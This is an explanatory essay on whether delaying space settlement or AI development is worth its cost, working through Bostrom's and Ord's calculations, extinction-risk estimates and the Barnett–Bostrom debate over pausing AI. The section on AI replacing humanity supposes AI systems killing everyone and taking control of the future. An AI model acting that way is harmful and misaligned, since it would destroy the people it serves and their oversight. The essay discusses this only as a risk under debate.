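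The estimate depends on humanity being early. If planets around small, long-lived stars rarely produce advanced life, then the time at which humanity appeared is unremarkable and needs no explanation. The loss also depends on how one values a rival's civilisation, since a rival would presumably do something with the galaxies it took. Someone who cares only about what humanity's descendants achieve would count all of those galaxies as lost, while someone who also values the rival's civilisation might count far fewer.

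## Does the small loss show that safety matters more than speed?

Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument about speed in *Astronomical Waste*. He counted the loss from stars that shine unused and left out the loss from receding galaxies. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxy groups around our own, has 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and 10¹⁷ a second might be enough to simulate a human brain. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. With ten billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

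The expansion of space hardly affects these figures, since even the Virgo cluster stays within reach for another 88 billion years. Bostrom left out the rest of the universe because it is harder to be sure that no other civilisation will get there first when the region is larger.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. They might also change whether settlement happens at all, by reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He reckoned that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but 1% of a billion years is 10 million, and a longer future would justify a longer delay. Using the biological estimate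 instead of 10²⁹ gives the same 10 million years, because either figure multiplies the loss from delay and the value of survival equally.

Bostrom addressed the argument mainly to utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing. He thought it would also hold under many other views, if they add up value across people and do not heavily discount the future.

### What a delay has to gain

Ord applies the same reasoning to the galaxies that expansion takes away. Losing thousands of stars every second sounds terrible, but he argues that for most purposes the relative loss is what matters. Suppose that the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies reached. If a delay loses a share *L* of them and raises the chance of success from *p* to *p′*, it pays when

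$$\frac{p'}{p} > \frac{1}{1-L}$$

To make up for a one-year delay, the chance of success has to rise by one part in 5.5 billion. Improving the quality of what people achieve in each galaxy by the same proportion would also be enough.

Raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% is a gain of one part in 80, which makes up for losing 1.23% of the galaxies. The expansion of the universe takes about 68 million years to put that many out of reach. A percentage point is worth more when success is unlikely, so going from 10% to 11% would make up for a delay of more than 500 million years. If extra galaxies add less and less value, as some people think, the loss matters even less.

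### The danger of waiting

The figure of 68 million years accounts only for lost galaxies, but humanity could also die out while it waits. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of around one in a million a year, or 5,500 times the share of reachable galaxies lost each year.

Published estimates are compatible with this figure but do not establish it. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates limits on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. It concludes that the risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000. These are all upper limits, so the true risk could be far smaller.

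The yearly risk of extinction would have to be very small to fall below the yearly loss. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, and the review *Extinction of the human species* reports disagreement over whether some people would survive a similar impact. If such an impact happened once every 66 million years on average and killed everyone, the yearly risk would still be about 83 times the yearly loss.

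A more complete rule is therefore to wait only while

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} > h + \frac{1}{5.5\text{ billion}}$$

where *h* is the yearly risk of extinction while waiting. The left side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success. With *h* at one in a million, going from 80% to 81% repays about 12,400 years of delay instead of 68 million. With *h* at one in a thousand, it repays about 12 years.

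*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) applies much the same rule to the launch of advanced AI, but without the term for lost galaxies. Binder was surprised at how easily it could turn out to be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

So background risk can be a much better reason to hurry than cosmic expansion. Settlements around other stars would protect humanity from a disaster on one planet. But humanity can get some protection without them, for example by deflecting asteroids, and hurrying could create new dangers.

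### When lost time matters more than lost galaxies

Delay also means lost time if humanity's future has a fixed end. In a later chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve showing how much value humanity produces each year, so the area under the curve is the total value. He defines an advancement as a change that makes everything in that future happen earlier by the same amount of time, δ*t*.

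Suppose first that the end date stays fixed, perhaps because a natural disaster sets it. Moving the curve earlier cuts out a strip at the beginning, where humanity produces its present yearly value *v*₀, and makes room for a strip at the end, where it produces *v*τ. The total changes by

$$\delta V \approx (v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$$

If a dangerous technology causes the end, progress may bring that forward too. Humanity then loses the strip at the beginning and gains nothing at the end:

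$$\delta V \approx -v_0\,\delta t$$

As long as life today is worth having, this kind of advancement makes the total slightly worse. For a delay, the signs reverse.

Reducing a near-term existential risk instead multiplies the whole expected future. If γₚ is the new chance of survival divided by the old one, the gain is

$$\delta V = (\gamma_p - 1)\,\bar v\,\tau$$

where *v̄* is the average yearly value and *τ* is the length of the future. Going from 80% to 81% makes γₚ equal to 1.0125, so the expected value rises by 1.25%.

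If humanity spends most of its future at a high, steady level, *v̄* is close to *v*τ − *v*₀. A year's delay then loses about one part in *τ* if the end date is fixed. The table compares this loss with the yearly loss from expansion.

| Length of humanity's future | Share of it lost by a year's delay | Compared with the loss from expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1 part in 1 million | 5,500 times as large |
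| 1 billion years | 1 part in 1 billion | 5.5 times as large |
| 5.5 billion years | 1 part in 5.5 billion | equal |
| 1 trillion years | 1 part in 1 trillion | about 1/180 as large |

In the first row, expansion is irrelevant because nothing could travel more than a million light years before the end. The 5,500 is the same number as in the calculation of natural risk, because a steady risk of one in a million a year gives humanity an expected future of a million years. Both figures measure the same loss, so adding them would count it twice.

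Ord thinks that an advancement could be worth more than risk reduction only if the final yearly value were far above the average. Suppose, for example, that a civilisation spreads at a steady speed and its yearly value is proportional to the volume it occupies. That value grows as the cube of time, so it ends at four times the average. Advancing by a year is then worth four average years, which, with a million years ahead, matches an improvement in the chance of survival of only about four parts in a million.

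According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing today's risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if later risk will be very low. He finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. Suppose that every century carried a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity could then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add just one. Raising the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81% would make up for less than six years of delay.

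Bostrom's and Ord's comparisons therefore depend on the future being long as well as on galaxies being lost slowly. Ord acknowledges that progress could matter more if it also changed the risk, for example by bringing defensive technologies sooner.

### Would delay make AI safer?

Recent disputes about speed and safety are mostly about AI. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, replied to Bostrom's argument on the EA Forum in January in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026). He considers extinction caused by AI very unlikely and doubts that delay would make it much less likely. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared, and that halting development would mostly interrupt that process.

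A commenter called titotal agreed that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. People can also learn from an accident only if someone survives it, and whether anyone would survive is in dispute.

Bostrom has since listed many ways a pause could backfire (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). He warns that work could move to less careful countries or to the military, that computing power could build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. He expects a short pause to achieve the most once a system capable of general human-level work exists, because researchers could then test the system itself.

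Ord's figure cannot settle this, because it doesn't measure whether delay raises or lowers the risk. The small loss of galaxies makes the effect on risk more important, but if a year's delay raised the risk by more than one part in 5.5 billion, the same arithmetic would be an argument against delay.

### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett also argues that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could leave nobody to settle the universe. If AI systems killed everyone, that would be terrible for the eight billion people alive, but the systems might go on to build a civilisation that spread from Earth through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement.

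Ord's point about quality is a strong reply. If an AI civilisation did even slightly less good with each galaxy than humanity's descendants would, preventing the replacement could justify a long delay. David Denkenberger similarly commented on Barnett's post that the choice between the two futures would matter enormously unless they were almost exactly equal in value. This shows only that the difference could be large, not which future is better, and some people expect an AI civilisation to be better.

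Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger also thought that eventual loss of control was likely, but not certain, and said that the stakes would still be astronomical even if its probability were 99.9999999%. Ord's figures support this if, as Denkenberger believed, a human future would be much better than an AI one. If an AI future were worth nothing and a delay secured the one-in-a-billion chance of keeping human control, that would offset the galaxies lost in about five and a half years of delay.

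Replacement is also not guaranteed. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, noted that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail and the AI would stop running.

### Predicting billions of years ahead

Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so Barnett does not believe anyone could know the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. He would give far more weight to the next few decades, when he expects AI to bring medical advances and greater prosperity.

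This seems right for most policies, but extinction is unusual because it is permanent. We don't need a detailed forecast of the next billion years to know that humanity would not recover from extinction. Ord gives this permanence as a reason why preventing an existential catastrophe can have lasting effects even when other improvements fade or would have happened anyway.

Two uncertain judgements remain: whether a particular delay would reduce the risk, and whether humanity's long future would be good. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, added that someone who appeals to ignorance about AI's harms cannot take its benefits for granted. New drugs, for instance, need years of trials however quickly AI invents them.

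### People alive today

The case for speed is much stronger on person-affecting views, under which people matter if they exist now or will exist whatever we do, and it is no loss if other possible people are never born. Discussing these views in 2003, Bostrom wrote that if nobody alive could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He called that a large disaster, but one on a similar scale to poverty and disease. He also thought people should accept at least a 1% chance that technology would let some people already alive live to see space settled. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want to reach such technology quickly, before people died of old age, and would have to balance that against the risk of extinction.

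His 2026 paper applies this view to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI cured ageing. Launching now then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. That is the paper's most quoted number, but it comes from comparing launching now with never launching.

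The next model allows people to wait while safety improves. The best wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1 in 40) before launch and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, the model favours launching at once. It gives these waits:

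| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually gains too little to be worthwhile. When it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

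The best wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. One in 40 is 2.5% a year, but Bostrom also says 170,000 people die each day, about 0.8% of the population a year. At the lower rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because today's population would age and die faster in the meantime.

In more elaborate versions of the model, the wait is often longer if distant years count for less or if people dislike gambling with their lives. It is shorter if life is expected to be better after launch, or if people who are old, sick or poor get priority. Overall, Bostrom suggests developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully.

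Bostrom does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete answer. In a preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse existential risk for future generations too, but set it aside. In a reply that appears to be his, he adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a better one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

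Barnett rejects giving possible future people so much weight that those alive now barely count. In comments on Bostrom's paper, he says he would reject this even if he thought AI was more dangerous, but admits his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die during those ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the number is about 620 million, even assuming AI could have saved everyone.

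These positions imply very different prices for a year's delay:

| What counts | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify one year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lost galaxies only, starting from an 80% chance of survival | 0.000000015 |
| The same, plus a natural extinction risk of one in a million a year | 0.00008 |
| Barnett's stated trade-offs | somewhere between 0.1 and 10 |
| Deaths among people alive today, all of them preventable by AI | 0.8 |
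| Bostrom's simple waiting model, at a 10% risk from AI | 2.2 |

The range for Barnett assumes that he would accept the same trade-off for each year of a long delay. A year's delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would be worthwhile in every row of the table, and Barnett says so. He opposes delay because he doubts that it would reduce the risk by nearly that much.
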